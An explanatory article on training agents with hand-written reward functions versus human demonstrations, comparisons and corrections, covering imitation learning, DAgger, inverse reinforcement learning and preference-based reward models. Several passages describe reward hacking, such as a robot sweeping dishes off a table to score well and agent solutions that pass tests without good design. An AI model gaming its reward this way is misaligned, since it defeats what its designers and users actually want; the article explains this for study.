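# Teaching agents by human annotation or by hand-written reward functions

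## What is the choice between annotation and a written reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying things and receiving a number that measures how well it is doing. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models that write software and operate computers. A programmer can write code that computes the number (a written reward), or people can teach the program by doing the task themselves or by judging what the program does (human annotation). The two methods require human effort at different times and fail in different ways, and many systems combine them.

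### Agents, rewards and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its chapter *Introduction* describes a learner that has to discover which actions yield reward by trying them. That learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. For a robot clearing a table, the environment includes the table, the crockery and even the robot's own motors and joints. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. It also places the computation of the reward outside the agent, even when the agent knows exactly how that computation works.

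At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. It is usually a neural network, and learning consists of changing it. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions from one attempt.

The agent's objective is the total reward over the whole attempt, not the reward at the next step. That total, counted from time $t$ to the final step $T$, is the return:

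$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Some tasks have no natural end, and then the sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which shrinks later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps after the next one counts for about 37% of its full value. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that the agent in effect looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 100 steps here. For a robot that acts ten times a second, that is ten seconds, a short horizon for clearing a table. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso, and defined the return as a plain sum without discounting.

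### A written reward for clearing a table

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, picked cleaning a table as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write, since the reward has to be a function of what the robot's sensors register. The difficulty shows up quickly if one tries. Put six dirty items on a table, and let the code count after every step how many remain:

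$$R_t = -(\text{items on the table after step } t)$$

Suppose one robot carries an item to a tray every 20 steps and finishes at step 120 with an undiscounted return of −414. Another robot sweeps all six items onto the floor with its forearm at step 10 and gets a much higher return of −54. The code works correctly, because it counts the items on the table and there are none. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that does not accomplish what the designer intended.

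Rewards in actual use are similar to this one. *SLAC* (2025) describes a robot that sweeps garbage from a table into a bag held in its left gripper, and one term of the reward encourages pushing the garbage off the table. On its own, that term would equally reward pushing the garbage onto the floor. In Holodeck's *CleanUp-TableAndroid*, a scenario in a robot simulator, the reward depends on how many pieces of trash an android pushes from a table into the adjacent bin. According to the documentation, the android can slide the trash off instead of picking it up. The designers wanted this shortcut because it makes the task easier. Whether a movement counts as solving the task or cheating can therefore depend on what the designers intended, which may not appear in the code.

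The obvious fix is to count items in the tray instead. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) does this when measuring how well a robot arm clears dinnerware. Progress is the share of objects in the tray, and success means all of them are there. Items on the floor now earn nothing. The robot is also supposed to set the dinnerware upright, but the formula has no term for that, so a bowl lying on its side counts in full. A designer could add terms for uprightness, breakage and spills, but would have to choose a weight for each and a way to measure it.

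Measurement is easiest in simulation, where the program already stores the position of every object. *ARS* (2026) includes a hand-written progress score computed from the simulator's state. For the instruction to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket, the code scores each can and averages the two scores. In a real kitchen, the designer needs a camera and software that recognises cans, and that software makes errors.

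Sutton and Barto also warn against using the reward to tell the agent how to do the task. They point out that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if that means losing the game.

### The same task taught by people

A person can clear the table and let the agent learn from the recording. Typically the person steers the robot's arms by remote control, so that the demonstration consists of actions the robot can perform, and training then adjusts the policy to copy them. Nobody has to specify that things shouldn't end up on the floor, because no demonstration ends that way. But this method requires a lot of recording. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes collecting about 101 hours of robot trajectories for one table-clearing task, in which the robot packs leftover food into a box, puts utensils in a tub and throws the trash away. Someone must also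 be able to do the task with the robot's body, and Christiano and colleagues note that this is hard when the robot has many joints and a very non-human shape.

People who could never steer the robot can still tell which of two attempts looks better. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, then chose one, declared a tie or said the two could not be compared. If the robot is clearing a table, one clip might show the gripper lowering a cup into the tray and the other a forearm pushing a cup towards the edge. Many such comparisons train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good behaviour is. The Bradley-Terry model links the network's scores to people's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) judges comparisons easier to give than ratings, but each one carries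 little information. Comparisons also become awkward when the two clips start from different situations, such as a full table and a nearly empty one.

Marking a single clip avoids that problem. The annotator watches one attempt and flags the moments when the robot gets closer to the goal, such as when its fingers close around a cup, or further from it, such as when the cup tips over. Cabi and colleagues introduced a variant in 2020 in which the annotator uses the mouse to draw a curve of the reward over time while the recording plays. Kaufmann and colleagues relay a concern that annotators may flag the short-term actions that are easy to judge and fail to convey what matters over a longer stretch, such as stacking plates so that the rest will fit.

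Finally, a person can watch the robot and correct it. When the forearm starts its sweep, the person takes over the controls, lifts the arm and places the cup properly. Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" only for changes made after the attempt and call a takeover during it an "intervention". A change made afterward gives the agent both the bad version and the improved one to learn from, whereas a takeover doesn't show what the robot would have done next. Some methods learn from the person's actions, and others treat the takeover as evidence that what the robot did just before was bad.

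### Judging outcomes and judging steps

An outcome judgement assesses only the end of an attempt, such as whether all six items are in the tray. A step judgement assesses a single action along the way, such as a grasp or a push. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, judging a whole attempt gives the annotator plenty of context but leaves the learner to work out which actions deserve the credit, while judgements of single steps are much easier to learn from but tedious to give. For example, if the robot places five items well and drops the sixth, judging the whole attempt as "failed" also counts against the five good placements.

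Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, encountered this problem with physical robots. One recorded attempt often contains competent work, a failure, several retries and a useful recovery. A policy that copies the whole recording learns the failure too, while discarding the recording loses the recovery. They use a model to divide each recording into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, so that training can keep the useful ones. With the same amount of human correction, success rates improved 1.5 to 3 times as much as when the policy trained on the human data alone. That comparison adds both robot data and the division into stretches, so it probably overstates what the finer judgements contribute by themselves.

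Judgements of individual steps can also come from outcome labels, without anyone judging the steps themselves. Amin and colleagues label each attempt by its outcome and train a second network, the value function, to estimate from any moment how much longer the robot needs to succeed. If ten seconds of work lower that estimate from 90 seconds to 60, the robot is 20 seconds ahead of the forecast, and those actions count as better than usual.

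### Code, reward models and judges in between

Either sort of judgement can come from a program or from a person. For the table, the options look like this:

| | Code computes it | A person supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 if every item is in the tray at the end, otherwise 0 | Watches the finished attempt and labels it a success or a failure |
| Steps | +1 each time an item enters the tray | Marks the moments where the robot gained or lost ground |

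A hand-written reward function applies the same rule to every trajectory, and anyone can read the rule. A reward model trained on human annotations scores the vast majority of moments, which annotators don't have time to watch. It can respond to qualities that are hard to put into code, like carelessness. But its scores are predictions of the annotators' judgements, and there is little reason to trust them on behaviour unlike anything the annotators saw.

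A language model that grades behaviour, often called an LLM judge, falls between the two, because people write the rule in English and a neural network applies it. *SkillWeaver* (2026) prompts such a judge to rate a robot's progress from 0 to 100 and to subtract points for severe damage to other objects, but only if the task is unfinished. A rule in plain English can have gaps too. Under this one, a robot that breaks a plate and then completes its task should get 100.

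Language-model agents learn from the same mix. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. An automated grader usually scores each attempt. The grader may be a verifier, which is a program that checks whether the agent completed the task (for instance, by running a software project's tests), or an LLM judge with a list of criteria. The same problem arises here as with the toppled bowl. One researcher they interviewed complained that many solutions pass the tests but only some are well designed.

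### Where the human labour goes

Both methods need human work. Roy describes writing a reward as manual trial and error, in which the designer drafts a function, trains an agent until it stops improving, looks at what the agent does, revises the function and trains again. For language-model agents, Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a single task with its grader costs roughly $200 to $2,000, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for reward hacking. Once the code is right, though, it can score attempts for as long as training lasts without taking any more human time.

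Annotation may need people throughout training. People can give demonstrations beforehand, but comparisons and corrections depend on the agent's current behaviour, which changes as it learns. Zhai and colleagues treat human labour as a central bottleneck because every round of training requires people to assess failures, step in and collect new data. They had two operators look after twelve robots. One steered the robots remotely, while the other walked the floor, calling for takeovers and putting objects back in place.

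The contrast in timing is only a tendency. A designer who discovers the sweeping robot halfway through training has to rewrite the reward code. Someone also has to put the plates back on a real table, whichever signal the robot learns from.

### What a training signal must do

A usable signal has to be cheap enough to query, reflect what people want, and hold up when an agent optimises against it.

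The simplest form of annotation, in which a person gives every reward live, takes too much human time to be practical. Christiano and colleagues worked with systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. At one judgement per second, a thousand hours requires 3.6 million judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the agent would have to wait for each answer, and that people find it hard to give consistent numbers. These problems make it appealing to write the reward in code, or to train a reward model that uses a modest number of human judgements to supply rewards throughout a long training run.

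Annotation has its clearest advantage in reflecting what people want, because people often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate. Still, the number of items on the table is a reasonable measure, because among the things a waiter might plausibly do, leaving fewer items nearly always means a better-cleared table.

The count fails when an agent optimises against it, because training searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no waiter would consider. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". The same requirement applies to reward models. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons while the agent was still learning kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If the robot starts sweeping in the third hour of training, an annotator may see clips of the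 sweep and can vote against them, whereas the item counter keeps rewarding it until somebody rewrites the code.

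## How does an agent learn from demonstrations?

A demonstration shows the agent what to do in each situation, so the simplest method, behavioural cloning, needs no reward. The agent learns from recordings to match each observation with the person's action, such as moving the gripper left when the camera showed a particular image. This resembles training a program to label photographs, except that the agent's actions affect what it sees next. If a robot nudges a cup, it then has to deal with the cup's new position.

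### Copying the demonstrator's actions

Suppose people record $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each. At step $t$ of demonstration $i$, the person had the observation $x_t^i$ and took the action $a_t^i$. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(a_t^i \mid x_t^i)$$

The term $\pi(a_t^i \mid x_t^i)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action the person took. Its negative logarithm is zero if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The sums run over every step of every demonstration, and dividing by $nT$ gives the average.

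This is the log loss, which language models also train on (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). A computer-use agent writes its actions as text, such as a click at given coordinates, so cloning a person's computer use is ordinary language-model training on different data. For a continuous action like a steering angle, designers often use the squared difference between the policy's output and the person's.

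The formula does not include the outcome, so a deviation that drops the cup can add as much to the loss as a harmless one.

### Why small errors compound

The training loss measures errors only in situations that demonstrators reached. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when the policy acts on its own, its errors can compound, because a mistake can lead it into situations the demonstrators never reached.

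Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's in a situation the demonstrator would have reached. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the policy never recovers, because no recording shows what to do from there, and it gets that step and all the later ones wrong. If each wrong step costs 1, the expected cost is at most

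$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make an error, and the other from the number of steps each error can affect. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the sum is 12.75 and the simpler bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is 25. If errors occur independently, the expected number of lost steps is 10.9 out of 50. A policy that recovered immediately after each error would lose $\varepsilon T = 0.5$ steps on average.

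Tasks have become much longer than that. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of test tasks for computer-use agents, takes more than 250 steps per task, against roughly 30 in the original OSWorld. At an error rate of 1% per step, the lengths compare like this:

| Steps | Chance of a run with no errors | Steps lost if the policy never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 4.2 | 0.3 |
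| 50 | 61% | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 8% | 159 | 2.5 |

The policy would need an error rate of 0.2% per step to have a 61% chance of completing 250 steps without an error. Real agents recover from some errors, so the third column is a worst case, not a forecast.

### Labelling the states the agent reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). It works as follows:

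1. A person demonstrates the task, and the policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy runs and ends up wherever its errors take it.
3. The person labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, the policy trains again, and the process returns to step 2.

The expected extra cost is now of order $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a robot needs four steps to pick up a dropped spoon, $u$ is 4 and the bound for 50 steps is 2. If it drops and breaks a plate, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. The $\varepsilon$ in this bound also covers the awkward situations that the policy's own actions lead to, so it may well be larger than the $\varepsilon$ of plain cloning.

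Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A simple linear controller learned from a person's steering, using a 25-by-19-pixel version of the picture. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all much alike and didn't teach the controller to recover from its mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck against one. The player trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free.

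The drawback is that the expert has to be available in every round. When a person takes over a physical robot, the correction has a similar effect, since the person acts from a situation that the robot's own policy produced. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) applies such corrections to two-armed robots doing household tasks such as laundry.

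### When cloning escapes the quadratic growth

For years the usual reading was that cloning is fundamentally worse than querying the expert on long tasks. Foster and colleagues dispute this. The classical argument takes a per-step error rate as given and multiplies it by $T$ twice. They instead bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the attempt, and they prove that with log loss this bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and need not grow with the length of the task. Their main result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

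$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the expert's expected return minus the clone's. $R$ is the largest possible return, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the clone falls short of the expert by at most 14% of the maximum return. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this bound is the same for 50 steps as for 500. If every step can earn a point, $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, as it does with DAgger.

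This result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly and the steps to share one set of network weights, which is normal in practice. The expert also has to be deterministic, but people clear a table in a different order each time. For experts who vary, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and when every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$ after all. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, querying the expert brings no general improvement, though they expect it to help in practice for reasons the theory leaves out.

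The two game experiments probably fall outside these conditions. A linear controller with 475 pixels as input is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering, and the Mario expert used information that the learner never had. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow on longer tasks, but the demonstrator in both was a trained program. So quadratic growth isn't inevitable, but it's not clear how often cloning from people avoids it.

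### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded demonstrations to work out what the person was trying to achieve. An algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and the agent trains on that reward. The agent can then practise in situations that no demonstrator entered, such as after it drops a spoon.

The search needs an assumption about how people choose actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse several, including the "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who usually picks good actions and sometimes worse ones:

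$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A(s,a'))}$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is zero for the best action in situation $s$. For any other action, it is minus the return lost by taking that action instead. A larger $\beta$ means a more consistent expert. At $\beta = 1$, the expert takes an action that loses 2 points about one seventh as often as the best one. The algorithm can then look for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

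Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the person did. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. The person may also never have faced a choice that would distinguish between two candidate rewards.

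The table-clearing example from the previous section shows the third problem. Demonstrations in which people carry the items to a tray are evidence against the reward that only counts what is left on the table, since sweeping the items off would have scored higher. But if every demonstrator also sets the bowls upright, the demonstrations fit both a reward for items in the tray and a reward for upright items in the tray. An agent trained on the first reward may lay the bowls on their sides.

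More recordings of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity about which reward is correct. Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the recordings leads to acceptable behaviour in the intended use. In the bowls example, some rewards that fit the recordings would lead to unacceptable behaviour.

A wrong assumption about people causes a different kind of error. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural research finds otherwise. If a nervous person carries one plate at a time, an algorithm that ignores nervousness might conclude that the person dislikes stacked plates. Learning the person's quirks from the same recordings doesn't solve the problem. Skalse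 and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the quirks together, with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate answers.

### Where the demonstrator and the agent differ

Some tasks have few capable demonstrators or none. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortage of good recordings of people using professional desktop software, and reports that the models tested failed about 60% of tasks in such software. *OS-Wizard* (2026) avoids the shortage by having a model explore specialised programs and training on the trajectories it produces. On ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Cloning also doesn't reward the policy for outperforming its demonstrator, which is partly why developers often follow it with reinforcement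 learning.

Demonstrators may also act on information that the agent lacks. The Mario planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner had only features of the picture. Similarly, a person demonstrating a computer task may remember a number from a window they closed ten steps ago. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents some of this missing information by providing the three latest screenshots and a written record of earlier steps.

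When a demonstrator clicks, the pointer is already on the right button, so a policy trained on a screenshot from that moment could learn to click wherever the pointer is. To prevent this, the software that processes the recordings uses the last distinct image from before the mouse began to move.

Cloning also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless recordings. Wang and colleagues allowed errors, because an agent that has seen only perfect work has no examples of noticing a mistake and fixing it. A language model compares the screenshots before and after each action and flags wrong or redundant steps. The agent is not trained on the flagged actions, but the written reasoning for later steps can mention the error and how to fix it.

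### Recording people at computers

Wang and colleagues' dataset, AgentNet, is the usual starting point for open research on computer-use agents. It holds 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. Annotators installed a recorder that captured the screen, mouse and keyboard while they worked on their own computers. A typical task produces thousands of tiny events, which software merges into actions such as "drag" or "type this text".

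A model trained to copy recorded human actions directly, using about 27,000 trajectories, completed 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a plausible line of reasoning before each action in the training data, the same number of trajectories gave 18.5%. The recorded clicks alone evidently left out much of what a model needs to generalise. The largest model reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark, but it was a bigger network trained on more human recordings, plus 8,000 trajectories made by other models.

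A later result looks worse for human data. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with UI-TARS 7B, a model already trained for computer use that scored 26.3% on OSWorld. Training it further on AgentNet lowered its score to between 8% and 10%. Training it instead on 93,000 trajectories generated by another model, Kimi-K2.5, raised the score to 45.0%. They attribute the drop to AgentNet's noisy annotation and its many short, single-application tasks.

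Training on the generated data ran for about six times as many steps, but that doesn't explain the gap, since the data already gave 27% to 31% after roughly 700 steps. Two other things complicate the comparison. Some of the practice desktops came from OSWorld's own example set-ups, so the training resembled the test. The student was also still copying a demonstrator, though this one was a capable model that could work continuously. People still influenced the process too, because the prompts that generated the tasks were styled after AgentNet's instructions.

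Other teams combine human demonstrations with generated trajectories. For *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) collected 36,000 human demonstrations through a browser extension, and a second person checked each one. Human recordings made up 23% of the training mixture and generated trajectories 57%; the rest taught the model to read web pages. The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent completed 78.2% of tasks on the WebVoyager benchmark and 35.3% on the harder Online-Mind2Web. In *WebChain*, Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026) released 31,725 human web trajectories with about ten steps each.

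Trajectory counts can be misleading because demonstrations vary so much in length. Nayak and colleagues' 10,000 tasks in 87 applications take up only 55 hours of video, or about 20 seconds per task. The 850 recordings in *AgentHorizon* (2026), made to test automated judges, average nearly 12 minutes each. Both are far shorter than the median task in *OSWorld 2.0*, which takes a person about 1.6 hours.

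More demonstrations can come from existing recordings. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) trains a model to recover clicks and typing from pixel changes in ordinary screen videos, so that tutorials can serve as demonstrations.

Meta announced in April that it would log employees' keystrokes and clicks, saying its models needed real examples of computer use, according to Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). More than 1,500 workers signed a petition against it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that by September Meta had suspended the programme after an internal leak exposed the collected data.

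### Recording people steering robots

Companies pay people to produce robot demonstrations because these don't accumulate as a by-product of office work. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. A centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers who together produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That's about one per trainer per minute over an eight-hour day.

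Demonstration datasets have grown quickly. According to *CLAP* (2026), DROID, a widely used older dataset, has 76,000 trajectories and 350 hours, and AgiBot World Beta has about a million trajectories and 3,000 hours. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) pools nine open datasets into more than 11,000 hours, though over 3,600 of those come from simulation, where software can multiply demonstrations with little effort. The largest of these datasets is *AIRoA MoMa* (2026), with over 80,000 hours from 56 Toyota robots at eight sites.

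*AIRoA MoMa* trained a model on 15,952 of those hours and then fine-tuned it for individual tasks. The robots succeeded in 60 of 70 trials, or 85.7%. Each trial covered one step of a task, from a prepared starting position. If failures are independent, three steps in a row would all succeed about 63% of the time. This estimate ignores the possibility that one step may leave an untidy starting position for the next.

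Collecting data in many places costs less when no robot is needed. For *TacClaw-Infinity* (2026), people used handheld grippers with cameras and touch sensors to record over 10,000 hours of more than 1,000 types of task. Policies trained on the recordings ran on three robots without any demonstrations from those robots.

Recent general-purpose models can also use a demonstration without any training on it. *JustRUA* (2026) put a demonstration into the prompt of GPT-6 Astra while the model controlled a two-armed robot. In a task with game tiles, the model passed the tile to its other arm only when it had a demonstration. With one, it got the plan right but didn't copy the upright grip needed for the final push, and it knocked over the row of tiles and scored zero.

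## How does an agent learn from human comparisons?

A person only has to recognise the better of two attempts, so comparisons can teach behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. The standard method is still the one Christiano and colleagues published in 2017.

### The training loop

The policy and the reward model learn at the same time, through three processes that run side by side:

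1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, out of the resulting trajectories, and a person compares them.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, and the policy switches to the updated predictions.

The agent never receives the task's true reward, even when the benchmark has one. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed behavior from an untrained policy, which gave the first reward predictions some data to rest on. Requests for comparisons became less frequent as training went on.

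The system trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of people's answers, and uses the average of their predictions as the reward. To choose which clips people compare, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three models' predictions differ most.

The people who compared the clips were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a short guide for each task. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the guide told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. For the Atari games, they first played the game for five minutes. On these benchmarks, then, the contractors were judging the clips by eye, using a criterion that somebody had already written down.

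### From choices to rewards

The reward model outputs a number for each step, but people judge whole clips. The Bradley-Terry model therefore adds up the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\right)}$$

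where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$. Chess ratings work on the same principle, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards in the two clips of the table-clearing robot add up to 2 for clip A, where the gripper lowers a cup, and to 1 for clip B, where the forearm pushes one. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 0.73$, so the model predicts that about 73% of answers will favour A.

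Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \left[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\right]$$

If the person chose A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. A tie sets both to one half, and pairs the person couldn't compare are left out. In the example, choosing A adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing B adds 1.31. If the person chose B, training raises B's total relative to A's.

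A comparison records which clip a person preferred, but not which moment decided the choice. Training adjusts the reward model's rewards for individual steps so that their sums fit many comparisons at once. If clips in which a cup reaches the tray usually win, regardless of what else happens in them, the simplest way to fit the comparisons is to give that moment a high reward.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The method therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability in the example from 0.73 to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.71$. The adjustment matters more when the clips are very different. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip by accident, the plain formula adds 10 to the loss and the adjusted one adds only 3, so the mistake distorts the reward model much less.

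### How well it worked

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agents learning from labels and used to score the results. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on labels from a simulated teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

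On the robot tasks, training on 700 human labels per task nearly matched training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the simulated teacher's labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the four-legged Ant, however, human labels were clearly better than the simulated teacher's, apparently because the instructions were to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The benchmark's own reward also includes a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

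The Atari results, with 5,500 human labels per game, were mixed. On most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. With simulated labels, the agent came close to the true-reward baseline on *BeamRider* and *Pong* but remained behind it on *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. On *Qbert*, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

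On the driving game *Enduro*, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the true reward. The game gives points for passing other cars, but an agent that explores at random hardly ever passes one, so it gets little to learn from. The contractors favoured any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent a signal much earlier.

Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the baselines are averages of three to five runs. One of the researchers provided the human labels for two of the robot tasks. The comparison between human and simulated labels on any one task is therefore weak evidence, although the overall pattern across the robot tasks is consistent.

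The method is mainly meant to teach behaviour that has no reward function. After 900 comparisons, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. After 800, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg. In *Enduro*, the agent learned from 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and the only test of success was whether the videos looked right.

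People can only teach the agent what the clips show. The benchmark's robot rewards include a penalty for large forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed it because viewers can't see those forces in a video.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find out what each component contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time, using simulated labels. The most important finding was that when all the labels came at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and optimizing for that part led the policy to behave strangely. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The early clips presumably contained many lost points and few won ones. Once the agent could return every ball, its games no longer resembled anything in the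 training data, and no new labels came in to correct the reward model's predictions.

Clips also worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks. Longer clips give more information than short ones, but less per frame. People need time to understand what they are looking at, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in proportion to length.

Another test trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead of learning from comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither version was consistently better. The simulated teacher's scores were perfectly accurate, so the test leaves out the main reason for using comparisons, which is that people give them more consistently than scores.

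Choosing the questions on which the reward models disagree helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards inside it and ignore where the clip starts and where it leaves the agent. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge by regret, which is how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done.

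Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that the agent could still get from situation $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Optimal behaviour has zero regret. The probability of preferring A has the same form as before, but with negative regret in place of the summed reward.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it puts the last cup in the tray, and the cup starts ten steps away. In clip A, the robot carries the cup two steps closer. In clip B, it carries the cup two steps further away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. But the best possible return goes from −10 to −8 in clip A and from −10 to −12 in clip B. The regret is therefore 0 for clip A and 4 for clip B, so the regret formula predicts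 that people will choose A 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues also give an example in which the two models rank two clips differently. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened, but most people would probably prefer the second.

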